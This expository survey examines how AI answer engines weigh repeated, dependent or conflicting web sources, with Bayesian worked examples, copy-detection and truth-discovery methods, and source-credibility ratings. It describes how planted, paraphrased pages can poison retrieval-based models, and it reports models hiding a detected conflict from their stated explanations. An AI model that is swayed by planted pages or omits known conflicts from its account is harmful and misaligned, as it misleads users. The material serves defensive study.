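All five models responded more to a separate observation than to a repeated report, the opposite of what the older open models did with repeated tables. Repetition even made GPT-6 Sol less likely to choose the repeated side. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports something similar for a smaller model, GPT-5-nano. In a simulated news feed, repetition didn't raise the model's ratings of how true a claim was, and it was mildly sceptical of repeated posts. However, repetition alone still moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 17 points.

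The second and third columns show that models can also fail to use a source's track record when they choose an answer. All five models could nearly always identify the observer with the better record, but this determined GPT-6 Sol's choice completely and had no effect on Qwen's. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same gap in medicine, where models gave too much credit to several papers from one clinical trial even though they recognised the shared origin. Testing whether a model can recognise a reliable source therefore doesn't show whether the model will rely on it.

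Instructions can sometimes close this gap. When the researchers restated the relevant facts for an older 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point to about 26. Organising the facts by source added nothing, but an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. None of these changes had much effect on a smaller Qwen model.

A model can also follow an instruction that is wrong. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and asked them to estimate the probability that a statement was true. The prompt described how reliable the reports were and how closely reports from the same source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the correct estimate.

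When told to count only the first report from each source, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so almost exactly in all 744 cases where the reports' errors were independent despite the shared source. This made their estimates worse, because the extra reports were real evidence. For a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made estimates worse when errors were independent and improved them when the reports were pure copies.

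These results are encouraging for prompts that explain where each report came from, but most web pages don't include that information. Thirteen posts from one vendor carry no note about their common origin, and no test described here shows that a model can infer it from the pages alone.

### When a page contradicts what the model learned

A page can also conflict with what the model learned in training, and either can be wrong. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and eat one rock a day, though the model had presumably learned that people shouldn't eat glue. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) points out that both answers faithfully reported a page the engine had found, the first a forum joke and the second satire.

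How often a page overrides what a model already knows depends on the task. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested models with a single page that contradicted their knowledge, without prompting them to recall it. Four of the five models followed the page in 94% to 100% of cases, however certain their own knowledge was. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to judge whether a claim was true, and after three reworded reports it accepted only 31% of false claims about facts that language models generally know. The comparison is rough because the models and claims differ, but a model probably draws on its own knowledge more when it judges a claim than when it answers from a page, as answer engines normally do.

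However, Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted only 41% of the claims that were legitimate updates to known facts. An engine that strongly favoured what it learned in training over what it read would reject some false claims, but also a lot of accurate news.

Language models are more likely to adopt a false claim from a document when the claim is plausible. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) selected questions on health, psychology and economics that five recent models could answer reliably, then gave the models a document arguing for a wrong answer. The models adopted the document's answer in most cases, and only about a third of all responses mentioned any conflict. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 kept to their own knowledge most often. The models were less likely to adopt answers from an older set of documents that made obviously absurd claims.

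Models sometimes detected the conflict but left it out of the explanation they gave with the answer. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, the conflict appeared considerably more often in the reasoning, which chat products often hide, than in the explanation.

The researchers also gave the models realistic tasks, such as writing a public leaflet based on the document. The models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already rate as likely. A false claim that melatonin is safe at twice the usual dose would therefore be more dangerous than a claim that it cures asthma.

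A model can also answer from its own outdated knowledge when a correct page is available. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with search often answer from the short extracts in the search results without opening the pages, and that those answers are more likely to be out of date. Supplying the relevant text directly reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. A model computes its output in a series of layers, and in some failures the answer from the page ranked above the outdated answer in the upper layers until the last few, where the order reversed.

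Pham and Tran argue that no fixed rule for choosing between page and memory can work everywhere. Let π be the share of pages that are right, and score each answer +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the model declines to answer. The average score of any fixed rule is then

S(π) = π × S(right pages) + (1 − π) × S(wrong pages)

Suppose a model that follows pages scores 0.70 when they are right and −0.65 when they are wrong, while one that relies mainly on memory scores 0.40 and −0.08. These numbers are close to some that the researchers measured. If 90% of pages are right, the model that follows them does better, averaging 0.57 against 0.35. If only half are right, the model that relies on memory does better, averaging 0.16 against about 0.03. The better rule therefore depends on π, the share of pages that are right, and a model can't switch to the better rule as π changes if it ignores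 π.

Some systems instead adjust to each question by measuring how strongly the page and the model disagree. That doesn't help much, because strong disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. One such method follows the page more closely when the disagreement is larger. When given wrong information on questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer unaided, it gave a wrong answer 70% of the time. The ordinary model gave a wrong answer 20% of the time and mostly declined to answer.

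Their own system has the model write down what it knows before answering, checks how consistently the model repeats each point over six attempts, and combines this with an estimate of π. When a larger Qwen model knew the answer but was given wrong information, these notes raised its share of correct answers from 8% to 67%. The tests used structured facts from Wikidata instead of web pages. The gains disappeared where the model had no relevant knowledge, so this approach would do little for a question about Ulvexa.

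### What the defaults get right, and where a planter gains

Following the pages is a sensible default when most of them are right and more recent than the model's training. But π may be zero for an invented supplement, and an engine that uses one value for every subject will give pages about that supplement as much weight as any others. Estimating π separately for each kind of question would be safer but harder.

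The preference for institutions is also reasonable, because an agency usually has more to lose from a false statement than an anonymous account does. But the agencies and newspapers in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues were invented, and the models preferred them because of their names. Many accounts in the Chinese promotional network have news-like names, which may therefore lead answer engines to favor them too.

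Newer models are good at using recent information, which matters for questions whose answers change, such as how many countries have same-sex marriage. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol based its choice almost entirely on which reported event was later and ignored the order of the text. Someone planting false information can easily put a recent date on a page, so an engine should check dates against something the page's author doesn't control, such as when the search engine first found the page.

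Someone who plants pages about a well-covered subject may only need to make a settled question look open. If an engine mistakes several reworded posts about melatonin for one side of a medical debate, it will repeat their claim, and its answer will meet the benchmark's standard for conflicting opinions.

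## How much should it count when several sources agree?

Suppose an answer engine finds ten pages that call melatonin safe for a six-year-old. It has to decide how much stronger that evidence is than a single page would be. Schuster and colleagues found that, by default, many models are swayed by repetition alone. Probability theory offers a better rule, but applying it requires knowing whether the writers reached the same conclusion independently, which pages rarely disclose.

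### The arithmetic of agreement

The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim that is as likely to be true as false has odds of 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

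Suppose a yes-or-no claim has even odds of being true, and a source is right about such claims 70% of the time. The source asserts the claim with probability 0.7 if it is true and, by mistake, with probability 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 7/3, so the source's assertion changes the even odds to 7 to 3, a probability of 0.70.

If several sources make their mistakes independently, their ratios multiply. Three sources give (7/3)³, or about 12.7, which is a probability of 0.93. Ten give (7/3)¹⁰, or odds of about 4,800 to 1. Mistakes are independent in this sense if one source's mistake doesn't make the same mistake more likely in another. Good sources often agree because they are all right, and that doesn't count against their independence.

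Now suppose that nine of the ten pages copied the tenth without checking it. All ten then assert the claim with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The ratio is 7/3 and the probability is 0.70, the same as for one page.

Usually the engine can't be sure which situation it is in. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the ten sources are independent and a 10% chance that they all copied one honest source. It then has to average over the two possibilities:

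- If the claim is true: 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.0254 + 0.0700 = 0.0954
- If the claim is false: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.000005 + 0.0300 = 0.0300

The ratio is 0.0954/0.0300, or about 3.2. A 10% doubt about independence has reduced it from about 4,800.

A planter does more damage than an honest source that others copy, because the planter would assert the claim whether or not it was true. If there is a 10% chance that one planter wrote all ten pages, the last term is 0.1 on both lines:

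- If the claim is true: 0.0254 + 0.1 = 0.1254
- If the claim is false: 0.000005 + 0.1 = 0.1000

The ratio falls to about 1.25, so the ten pages are weaker evidence than a single page from an honest source that is right 70% of the time.

Suppose the engine also finds a source that is right 95% of the time and denies the claim. Its ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, against the claim, so the engine divides the odds by 19.

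| Pages that assert the claim | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true | Probability after the 95% source denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent | 12.7 | 93% | 40% |
| Ten independent | 4,784 | 99.98% | 99.6% |
| Ten, all copied from one honest source | 2.33 | 70% | 11% |
| Ten, with a 10% chance of such copying | 3.2 | 76% | 14% |
| Ten, with a 10% chance of a single planter | 1.25 | 56% | 6% |

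Ten independent sources easily outweigh one better source. But if the ten pages might have been planted, they can outweigh it only if the engine puts the chance of planting below about 1 in 640.

Such small doubts matter because ten independent sources that are each right 70% of the time would all be right less than 3% of the time, whereas ten pages by one author always agree. When all ten agree, the engine should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that they share an origin. In these examples, it rises from 10% to about 80% for honest copying and 89% for planting.

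More agreement can even weaken the case for a claim. With a 10% chance of a planter, the ratio peaks at 3.3 with three pages and falls with each additional page. It falls steeply because independent sources this unreliable would probably have disagreed. If each source were right 99% of the time, ten agreeing pages would be unsurprising, and the ratio would fall only from 9.8 with two pages to 9.1 with ten. Even then, it could never exceed 10, because there would be at least a 10% chance of seeing any number of agreeing pages if the claim were false.

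A page that the planter could not have written is therefore especially valuable. Suppose one of the ten pages is on a hospital's own site, and the hospital is also right only 70% of the time. The hospital's page multiplies the odds by 2.33, while the other nine together multiply them by only 1.36.

The 10% in these examples is arbitrary. It would be far too high for melatonin, because no seller could have written everything hospitals publish about it, and far too low for Ulvexa, the invented supplement. The engine also needs to estimate how often each source is right, which is a separate problem.

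### Does a follower's agreement add anything?

Philosophers have argued about whether people who depend on the same source add anything by agreeing. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman asked how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether to side with the one who has more supporters. Goldman's examples include a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour heard from four people who all accepted it uncritically.

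Goldman's argument uses the same likelihood ratios. Let X be the event that the first expert asserts a claim and Y the event that the second one does. The ratio for both together is

P(X, if true) / P(X, if false) × P(Y, given X and if true) / P(Y, given X and if false)

The second fraction measures what the second expert adds. For a blind follower, it is 1 divided by 1, so the follower adds nothing. Someone who repeats only 80% or 40% of the guru's claims also adds nothing if they repeat the guru's mistakes at the same rate as the guru's correct claims. To add anything, the second expert must be more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

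Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument rests on an "illegitimate assumption". In *Rumour Has It* (2006), Coady also defended rumours as a source of justified belief. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013, and Barnett sets it out and tries to answer it in *Belief Dependence* (2019).

Lackey distinguishes between people who parrot a source and people who rely on it but use their own judgement. In Barnett's example, a student called Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad double-checks the answer, or copies Beth because he has good reason to think she is reliable, his agreement gives an observer further evidence. Lackey accepts that Chad's agreement adds nothing if he copies blindly, but argues that this is because he forms his beliefs irrationally. Lackey sees no need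 for a general rule against counting dependent opinions.

A source that copies another but checks what it copies can be nearly as useful as an independent source. Suppose Beth is right 70% of the time, and Chad copies her answers but catches half of her mistakes. He then agrees with her every time she is right and half the time she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds that her answer is correct, from 7/3 to 14/3. That is a probability of 0.82. If Chad had worked independently and been right 70% of the time, the probability that their shared answer was correct would have been 0.84.

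Goldman's formula gives the right answer in this case too, and Goldman explicitly allows for a second expert who examines the first one's reasons and then agrees. Lackey's examples count against the cruder rule that anyone who relied on another source adds nothing. An answer engine using that rule would give the same weight to a newspaper that phoned a doctor to confirm an agency report and a site that copied the report automatically. Distinguishing checking from copying doesn't help planted posts, because their author has no reason to check the claim.

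Sources can be dependent without copying one another. Barnett imagines one person who judges the sex of a chicken by its head movements and millions who judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say male and the one says female, an observer should consider both sexes equally likely, even if the millions have never met. Because the millions all used the same method, they were certain to agree, so together they count as only one opinion. Health websites that all rely on the same small trial are in much the same position, even if their writers never read one another's work.

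Barnett's test, whether someone could have predicted the agreement in advance, needs care when copying involves chance. Suppose Chad rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six, and copies her answer otherwise. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but it adds no information for anyone who has seen Beth's. Goldman's ratio handles this case without adjustment, because Chad agrees with Beth five times out of six whether she is right or wrong.

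An engine that knows nothing about how sources are related should not presume they are independent, because even a small chance of a common origin removes most of the value of ten agreeing pages. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may presume independence until there is evidence against it. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field so often share influences.

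Separate reports of the same evidence add something. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, imagine two friends who say there will be a storm tomorrow. Each is passing on a weather report that is right 80% of the time, and might misreport it. The first friend raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends saw different weather reports, and to 76% if they saw the same one. If they saw the same one, the second friend mainly helps to establish what the weather report was. However many friends saw that one report, they could not raise the probability above 80%. Similarly, nine newspapers that quote a health agency are good evidence of what the agency said, but they don't make the agency any more likely to be right.

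Pilditch and colleagues also describe a problem their method can't solve. Suppose a third friend, Danny, talks to the other two and says there will be a storm, and you hear only from Danny. His word should count for less if the other two saw the same weather report. But the standard tool for such calculations, a Bayesian network (a diagram of what influences what, with probabilities attached), can't calculate how much less, because the answer depends on how Danny combined what he heard, so someone has to supply that figure. An engine has the same problem with an article stating that "experts agree" if it can't determine how the journalist counted them.

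### Finding copies through shared mistakes

Web pages often don't credit the pages they copy, so an engine may have to infer copying from their contents. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) does this by looking for shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful bookstores will both list a book's actual authors, so their agreement is weak evidence of copying. Leaving out the same co-author is stronger evidence, because independent bookstores rarely do that.

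Their method compares two sources item by item. In terms of odds, the formula is

odds of copying after = odds before × Aᵗ × Bᶠ × Cᵈ

Here t is the number of items on which the sources give the same true value, f the number on which they give the same false value, and d the number on which they differ. The three factors are

- A = 1 + cε/(1 − ε)
- B = 1 − c + cn/ε
- C = 1 − c

Here, c is the share of a copier's values that it copies, ε is the error rate, and n is the number of possible wrong values for each item. For their test on bookstores, the researchers set c to 0.8, ε to 0.2 and n to 100. With these settings, each true value that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each false value they share multiplies the odds by about 400, and each value on which they differ divides the odds by five.

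Suppose two bookstores agree on twelve books and differ on one, and the initial chance that one copied the other was 20%. If all twelve shared listings are correct, the chance of copying rises to 31%. If one of the twelve is wrong, it rises to 99%.

Using the formula requires knowing which values are false, and finding that out requires knowing which sources copied from which. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between the two problems. Their program estimates the copying, discounts the copied votes, picks the most likely value for each item, and then estimates the copying again.

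In one example, five databases list the employers of five computer scientists. Two of the databases copied a third, with some changes, and a simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. A program that checks for copying at first estimates an 87% probability of copying between the two independent databases, because they share three values. The estimate falls to 18% once the program classifies those values as true. Discounting the copies corrects two of the three errors, and giving more weight to accurate databases corrects the last one.

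The program reduces a probable copier's vote instead of removing it, because a copier may have found some values independently. For example, if three sources agree and there is a 40% chance of copying between each pair, they count as about 2.1 votes.

The researchers tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers. A majority vote got 71% of the author lists right. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and also accounting for the bookstores' accuracy raised it to 87%.

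A method that considered sources' accuracy but didn't check for copying reached only 79%. In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, it did worse than a simple majority vote. Sources that copy one another agree often, so a program that judges accuracy by agreement will overrate them. Being copied did not guarantee quality either. A vote among only the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most was right for 58% of the books.

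### Why planted paraphrases are harder to catch

Dong and colleagues also simulated sources that tried to mislead the program. A group of falsifiers, made up of a leader and followers that copied it, tried to overturn true values supplied by 25 other sources, only five of which were independent. When the followers copied everything, even a thousand falsifiers could not overturn one value. When each follower copied half of the leader's values and picked the rest at random, six falsifiers could overturn one. Only four were needed when the leader was right about everything else and the followers copied 80% of its values. Overturning five values in that way took more than 700 falsifiers. The method is therefore weakest against someone who plants a single false claim and is accurate about everything else.

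The method compares facts, not sentences, so rewording alone doesn't defeat it. But copying often shows in incidental details, such as a misspelt name or a wrong date, and someone who paraphrases can leave those out. Planted posts also give the program little to compare. The researchers looked for copying among pairs of bookstores with at least ten books in common, whereas an account that praises Ulvexa may share only one claim with other sources.

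The test is also less useful when a question has few possible wrong answers. If an item has two possible wrong values instead of a hundred, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 8 instead of 400. "Is Ulvexa safe?" has very few possible answers, so agreement on a wrong one would be weak evidence of copying. In a data void, there may also be no honest page to show that the answer is wrong.

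Other traces of a common origin can survive rewording. Tang and colleagues found that the Chinese promotional network wrote many titles from templates. One template, for a "top ten" list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. The accounts also promoted the same clients at the same time. For the median lesser-known client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when one account promoted the client, another did too. If the accounts had chosen their weeks independently, the figure would have been about 29%.

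Timing is weaker evidence when it has an innocent explanation. A product launch or a new medical study can lead unconnected writers to publish in the same week. Even in this network, the overlap was clearly greater than chance for only 98 of the 175 clients tested. Finding these patterns also requires the publishing histories of many accounts. An engine would have to collect these in advance, because it can't reconstruct them from the seven passages it reads for one answer.

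A long passage shared by two pages is more direct evidence that they aren't independent. In one answer about road bikes, Baidu's assistant Wenxin cited two pages for the ranking that made the network's client "king". One came from a known network account, and the other was on PCauto, a site outside the platforms the researchers had searched. The two pages shared a 2,630-character passage. A reader would have seen two sources for what was really one text, although the researchers couldn't tell which page had it first.

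Tang and colleagues recommend that engines treat pages from one coordinated group as dependent evidence. In the arithmetic above, the whole group would get a single ratio, close to 1 if its author would have made the claim whether or not it was true. Deleting duplicates would be cruder, and Schuster and colleagues warn against removing repeated information without regard to its source. An engine that did so might keep a copy on an advertising site and delete the health agency's original.

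### When a mistake becomes its own source

Honest publishers also spread one another's mistakes. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, 2009) mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt for a second time. An engine that counted the sites carrying either story would have found many that agreed.

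Circular reporting is harder to spot, because the original publisher ends up citing sources that repeated its mistake. In July 2008, for example, an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say as a joke that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". According to a 2014 *New Yorker* account, the name then spread to hundreds of websites, British newspapers and a book from a university press. Wikipedia eventually cited a 2010 newspaper article as evidence for the name.

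An engine that checked Wikipedia against the newspaper would have found that they agreed, along with a citation that appeared to show where the claim came from. But if the newspaper got the name from Wikipedia, the only source for both was the student, who had made it up. By then the name was also becoming real, because people were using it for the animal. The pages were reasonable evidence of that use, but no evidence that anyone had used the name before 2008.

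Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, so its edit history shows that the student's edit came before the newspaper article later cited to support it. Comparing the pages as they stood in 2014 would not have shown which came first. An engine can detect this kind of circular sourcing by tracing a claim to its earliest dated appearance. This is much harder with sites that change their pages without keeping old versions, unless the engine or a public archive saved a copy at the time.

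## How can an engine tell how reliable a source is?

To calculate how much agreement between sources should count, an engine needs an estimate of how often each source is right about similar claims, such as 70% of the time. Web pages don't come with this figure, but an engine can estimate it from the source's own claims, take it from people who rate websites, or get one from a language model.

### Estimating accuracy and truth together

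An engine doesn't know at the start how often each source is right or which claims are true, and it needs each to estimate the other. Truth discovery, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) review in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, estimates both together. A program starts with a guess at each source's accuracy, uses those guesses to judge which claims are probably true, updates the accuracy estimates from those judgements, and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing.

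In one common version, each source votes for the value it gives, and its vote has the weight

weight = ln(nA / (1 − A))

Here A is the source's accuracy, n is the number of possible wrong answers and ln is the natural logarithm. The program adds up the votes for each value and converts the totals into probabilities:

P(value) = e^(votes for the value) / sum of e^(votes) over all n + 1 possible values

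A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a source that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of ln(7/3), the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for such a source in the earlier examples. The weight rises with the number of possible wrong answers, n, because two sources are then less likely to make the same mistake by chance. A source that guesses at random is right 1/(n + 1) of the time and gets a weight of zero.

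Suppose three websites list how many milligrams of melatonin four products contain.

| Source | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Product 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Newspaper | 1 | 3 | 3 | not listed |
| Shop | 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

If each product has ten possible wrong amounts and the program initially gives every source an accuracy of 0.8, each vote has a weight of ln 40, or about 3.69.

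For product 1, the hospital and the newspaper both list 1 mg, which gives that amount a total of 7.38, against 3.69 for the shop's 2 mg. The probability formula converts these totals to 1,600 and 40, and counts each of the nine amounts that no source listed as 1. The probability of 1 mg is 1,600/1,649, or 0.97, and the probability of 2 mg is 0.02. Products 2 and 3 also have two votes against one, so their figures are the same. Product 4 is a tie, and each of the two listed amounts has a probability of 0.45.

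A source's new accuracy is the average probability of the values it gave. For the hospital, this is (3 × 0.97 + 0.45)/4, or 0.84. The program then votes again with the new weights.

| Source | Vote in round one | Accuracy after round one | Vote in round two | Accuracy after round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 3.69 | 0.84 | 3.96 | 0.92 |
| Newspaper | 3.69 | 0.65 | 2.94 | 0.68 |
| Shop | 3.69 | 0.37 | 1.76 | 0.25 |

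In round two, the hospital's 5 mg for product 4 rises to 0.78 and the shop's 10 mg falls to 0.09. The program breaks the tie using the two sources' records on the other products, with no information that one of them is a hospital.

TruthFinder, an early system of this kind that Yin, Han and Yu described in 2008, uses a different formula. It assumes that a claim is wrong only if every site making it is wrong, so two independent sites that are each right 80% of the time give a confidence of 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96. Similar claims raise each other's scores and conflicting ones lower them. TruthFinder also scales its scores down to account for sites copying one another.

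Copying is the main danger. Suppose the newspaper's list disappears and the shop sets up a review blog that repeats all four of the shop's figures. After one round, the program gives the shop and the blog an accuracy of 0.98 and the hospital 0.27. Even if the hospital started at 0.99, its figure would lose the first vote on a disputed product by 990 to 1,600 for the two planted ones. If unknown sites also started at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the hospital would beat two of them by 990 to 100 but lose to three, which would score 1,000. An engine therefore has to look for copying before it estimates accuracy this way.

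The starting values in this example are guesses, and real systems also depend on such choices. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), an experimental comparison, concludes that the methods' assumptions and complicated settings make them hard to apply to the web's varied information. The methods are also hard to compare, because researchers usually know the right answers for only a small part of the data, and *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), which tested twelve methods, found that this biases the results.

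### Google's attempt to score the web

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied truth discovery to much of the web. The Google researchers used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple facts from more than two billion pages. Each fact had a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

These extraction programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained. A simple method would count a program's errors against the page it misread, so the researchers estimated the two kinds of error separately.

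Their example has eight pages and five extraction programs. Four of the pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. The programs make mistakes, so they extract "USA" twelve times and "Kenya" twelve times, which looks like a tie.

For each program, the method estimates R, the probability that it extracts a fact the page does state, and Q, the probability that it extracts a fact the page doesn't state. When a program extracts a fact, the method adds ln(R/Q) to the evidence that the page states it. When the program doesn't, the method adds ln((1 − R)/(1 − Q)), which is usually negative. The best program in the example has an R of 0.99 and a Q of 0.01, so the method adds 4.6 if it extracts the fact and −4.6 if it doesn't. The worst has an R and Q of 0.17, so the method adds zero either way. That program had extracted "Kenya" from a page that says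 "USA", but its mistake no longer affects the estimate of what the page states. Without the misreadings, four pages support "USA" and two support "Kenya". If every page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, the probability of "USA" is 99.5%.

Answer engines have the same problem, because a language model now reads the sources for them. If the model mixes up two doses on a hospital's page, an engine that keeps a record of the hospital's claims could count the error against the hospital. Before judging the hospital by a claim, the engine should check that the page contains it.

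Dong and colleagues scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites for trustworthiness. They checked by hand 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method found trustworthy sites that few others link to. It also gave low scores to popular but unreliable sites. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

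The program ranked true facts above false ones much better when the researchers set the initial accuracies using Freebase, a large public database of known facts. A standard measure of that ranking rose from 0.44 to 0.69. The researchers also used Freebase to grade the results, so some of that gain may be circular.

The hand check also found that 12 of the 100 high-scoring sites had too few interesting facts. A site about Hindi films, for instance, can score well by repeatedly stating that its films are in Hindi. The researchers left out copy detection because it did not yet work at the scale of billions of sources. The method also needs facts with a definite value, such as "melatonin, recommended dose, 1 mg", so it can't assess a claim like "melatonin is probably fine for short periods".

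### Ratings by people

Several organisations rate whole websites, mostly news sites. NewsGuard, which also ran the audit of Russian propaganda in chatbots, scores them from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, these include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, and a score below 60 marks a site as unreliable. The score describes how an outlet works, not the probability that one of its claims is right, so an engine can't put it straight into the formulas above.

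*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found correlations between pairs ranging from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It also combined the sets into one list of 11,520 websites. The examples below, on a scale from 0 to 1, show that raters can rank sites in a similar order and still disagree sharply about one of them.

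| Website | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Panel of fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

An engine that excluded every site rated below 0.60 would keep or drop Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, depending on whose ratings it had bought.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts' general agreement may reflect real differences in journalistic standards. That is plausible, but raters with similar backgrounds could also agree because they have the same biases. The researchers concede that any bias shared by all the raters would carry over into the combined list.

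They also left out twelve domains, including YouTube, Facebook, Medium and WordPress, because people don't normally consider them news sites. This was sensible for a study of news, but it leaves an engine without ratings for some of the sites it cites most.

Wikipedia's editors use a more flexible system, a public list of sources whose reliability they have debated repeatedly, with verdicts that range from "generally reliable" to "deprecated". A verdict can cover only part of a site. For Forbes, the editors accept articles by staff but consider those by outside contributors generally unreliable. They rate Fox News by subject and the technology site CNET by date, with CNET's lowest rating for the period after it began to publish AI-written articles. But the list covers only a few hundred sources, and a site's absence from it means only that editors haven't debated it often.

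### Language models as raters

Having people rate sources is slow and expensive, so researchers have asked whether language models could do it. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility. Their published results cover models from 2024.

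The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with those of human experts. The researchers suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each site that they saw in training, and that they agree because they share much of their training data. If so, asking nine models is not much better than asking one, and planters could influence future models' ratings by publishing fake reviews of news sites.

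Larger models more often declined to rate a site they didn't know, and smaller ones made more errors. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which uses aldf.org. Only 41% of the sites got a rating from every model. Prama and Islam, in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, found the same difference between large and small models even though they asked only about Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets.

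Showing a model the site's content can help, but it also makes the rating depend on style. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave three models the text of 2,302 news homepages. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also rejected a third of the reliable ones. The models' stated reasons for trusting a site included a neutral tone, which someone planting a source can easily imitate, especially with a language model.

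*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) found correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 between three open models' ratings and those of the experts at Media Bias/Fact Check. However, the study covered only 47 US and German outlets, and two of the models sometimes mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check in their reasoning. Those models may have reproduced the experts' ratings from training data instead of judging the outlets. Reproduced ratings could still be useful for well-known newspapers, but not for a site that no expert has rated.

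### Using reliability to choose pages

A simple way for an engine to use reliability ratings is to multiply each page's relevance score by a weight for its type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) uses hand-set weights of 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

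Suppose a shop's page scores 0.90 for relevance to the parent's question about melatonin, and a health agency's page scores 0.60. If the engine treats the shop as an unknown source, adjusting for reliability changes the scores to 0.32 and 0.54, and the agency's page ranks above the shop's.

The researchers tested this on 120 health documents, ten of which contained false claims they had planted. Across ten questions, the share of the top five results that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%, but a document counted as relevant if it was on topic, whether or not it was correct. The planted documents' share of the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, and for two of the questions it rose.

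Even that small improvement depended on accurate labels. The planted documents were labeled with their true, low-rated source types, and when the researchers gave some of them higher-rated labels, they were harder to keep out. The scoring also creates an incentive to hide AI authorship, since text of unknown origin scores higher than text disclosed as AI-generated. The study used ten questions and did not test for statistical significance, so it is best read as a demonstration.

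In a data void, multiplying each page's score by a factor for its source type may have no effect. If every page about Ulvexa comes from an unknown source, the engine multiplies all the scores by 0.35 and the order stays the same. The low factor is useful only if the engine also passes it to the model that writes the answer. Yang and Menczer suggest giving the model each source's credibility rating along with its text.

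Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, do this without any outside ratings. Their system converts each retrieved page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far apart the pages are. It assumes that an ideal "true" document exists and that each page lies at some unknown distance from it. For three pages i, j and k, the distance for page i is

distance of i from the truth = ½ × (d(i,j) + d(i,k) − d(j,k))

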